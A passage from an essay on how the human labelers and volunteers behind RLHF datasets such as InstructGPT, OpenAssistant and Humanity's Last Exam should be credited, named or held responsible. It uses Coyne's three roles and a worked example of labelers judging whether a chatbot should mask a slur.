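Even if each labeler was replaceable, OpenAI could not necessarily have done without all of them. The program needed a scoring rule that someone had already written, and nobody had written one for judging answers to customers' requests. Researchers are often replaceable too. A commenter on Christiano's retrospective argued that another team would have developed something as good as RLHF. Historians normally include the people who did something, even if others could have done it.

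If labelers are interchangeable, it is better to credit them as a group than individually. Readers would learn more about InstructGPT from a sentence about 40 people's rankings than from 40 biographies. Individual credit makes more sense when one person's contribution was distinctive or unusually large. A history of WebGPT, for example, could reasonably describe what its five main contractors did.

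Group credit also makes it easier to decide how far credit should extend. Williams and Miceli point out that chatbot users do unpaid work when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and want companies to recognize it as labor. A developer couldn't list millions of users by name, but it could report how many judgments came from users and how many from paid labelers.

Others object that labelers merely followed instructions. When labelers apply a rule exactly as written, most of the credit for the resulting behavior belongs to whoever wrote the rule.

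The same reasoning applies to blame. If OpenAI's instruction to reward humility made InstructGPT hedge too much, the labelers who followed it were not responsible for the hedging. Anyone who blames labelers for a model's faults but credits researchers for its virtues needs a reason for treating blame and credit differently.

Instructions also left a lot undecided. OpenAI told its summarization labelers that they would learn through practice how to weigh one quality against another. Aya's guidelines set standards for grammar and clarity, but volunteers decided what was worth including. The volunteer who coordinated the Telugu work said contributors added as many examples as they could find of *Sathakam*, a traditional form of poetry that chatbots barely understood.

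OpenAssistant's volunteers worked under rules much like those of paid labelers. They were supposed to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore their personal beliefs. They could propose changes to the rules on the project's public code page, but volunteers who only followed the rules could also opt in to the list of names thanked publicly.

Authorship has stricter requirements. Under the widely used rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must contribute substantially to a study's design or data, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and accept responsibility for the whole work. People who meet only some of these conditions should be named in the acknowledgments instead, with their permission.

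The main contributors to WebGPT's data probably met the requirement about data, but someone who ranked two answers for OpenAssistant probably did not. The committee also says that people who have contributed substantially should have the chance to help revise and approve the paper, so researchers cannot fairly exclude them by never asking. But few labelers could answer for an entire paper on reinforcement learning, and some would not want to.

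These are rules for medical journals, and machine learning papers do not always follow them. One exam question asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced Hebrew. Its writer can vouch for the answer but probably not for the measurements of the models' overconfidence. Phan and colleagues reduce this problem by listing authors under separate headings, including organizers, dataset contributors and auditors. OpenAssistant kept authorship narrow, and its authors accepted responsibility for any violation of rights during data collection.

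Privacy is a good reason to let labelers stay anonymous, but projects can still credit those who want to be named. OpenAssistant and Humanity's Last Exam both let contributors choose, and many of the exam's question writers declined to be named. Labelers who depend on a vendor for work are less free to choose, so someone outside their management chain should ask them. Those who decline should still receive full pay and be included in the description of the work.

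### What each role would earn

Coyne's three roles for labelers (extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and holding authority) are about how to design training, but they also help determine what kind of credit labelers deserve.

| Labeler's role | Comparable role elsewhere | Suitable credit | Who is responsible for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending designers' judgment | Laboratory technician | Acknowledgment, by name if the labeler agrees | Mainly the developer |
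| Evidence about facts | Expert adviser | Credit for specific expertise, and possibly authorship | The expert for the advice, the developer for using it |
| Evidence about a community's views | Survey respondent | A description of who took part and how the developer chose them | Mainly the developer |
| Authority | Member of a citizens' panel | A public record of the panel and its decision | The panel for its decision, the developer for carrying it out |

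For InstructGPT, which Coyne places in the first role, this supports roughly what OpenAI did when it named its labelers in the acknowledgments. A fuller credit would also have described how the labelers divided the work.

Coyne classes the labelers' work on Anthropic's 2022 assistant as evidence, because the researchers let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If their work is evidence of the public's views, readers most need to know who the labelers were as a group. The fact that about 20 people produced most of the data matters more for judging that evidence than their names do.

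Labelers seldom have authority in Coyne's sense. Doing the job does not by itself give a single labeler authority, but Coyne suggests that a group can have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by the group. None of the labeling projects in this history meets both conditions. OpenAssistant came from a large community, but 89% of the volunteers it surveyed were men and their median age was 26.

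In Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on Constitutional AI, members of the public choose the principles and a model applies them. These people have a stronger claim to have shaped the model's behavior than most labelers do, even if they never compare two answers.

Too much credit can mislead as well. Coyne warns that a company might present its labelers as independent while controlling their judgments, so that responsibility for harm appears to shift to them. Calling InstructGPT's labelers its makers, without qualification, could have a similar effect by suggesting that about 40 contractors decided to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, when OpenAI's researchers made that decision.

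### One comparison, judged three ways

One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should reproduce offensive words from popular music. Suppose a user asks it to explain a verse that contains a slur. Answer A quotes the verse in full. Answer B gives the same explanation but replaces most of the slur with dashes. Of 100 labelers, 60 choose B and 40 choose A.

If the labelers are extending the designers' judgment, the company's policy determines the right answer. If that policy says to mask slurs, the 40 who chose A made a mistake, and the company can correct their labels before training. The labelers deserve thanks for applying the policy to a case its writers had not considered, but credit or blame for the policy belongs to the company. A historian should ask who wrote it.

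If the labelers are evidence of what a community thinks, the 40 votes for A are part of the finding. The company should train the reward model to reproduce the split, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a reward gap of

$$r_B - r_A = \ln \frac{60}{40} \approx 0.41$$

With a random sample of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the company has only weak evidence that most people prefer B. A published account should include how the company found the labelers, where they live and exactly what it asked them. Publishing the labelers' names would not strengthen the evidence and could expose them to abuse over a sensitive subject.

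If the labelers have authority, they decide what the chatbot should do rather than report what people find offensive. The company must first have recruited a representative panel and agreed to accept its decision. If the agreed rule is a majority vote, 60 votes out of 100 oblige the company to mask the slur, even if its own researchers would rather quote it. A history of the chatbot should then credit the panel with the decision. It should also report the 40 dissenting votes, because the panel's authority comes from its procedure rather than from the correctness of its answer.

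The panel's members could be named or kept anonymous. Coyne compares such groups to legislatures and, drawing on the philosopher David Estlund, to juries. Legislators usually vote under their own names so that the public can hold them to account, while some courts protect jurors' identities so that nobody can threaten them. The jury is probably the better model for a panel deciding about slurs, which would mean keeping its members anonymous.

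The labelers' pay should not depend on which of these roles they have, because in each role they read the same verse, spend the same time on it and face the same risk of distress. A company still owes panel members a fair wage when it gives them the final say, and printing labelers' names does not make up for low pay when they only apply the company's policy.
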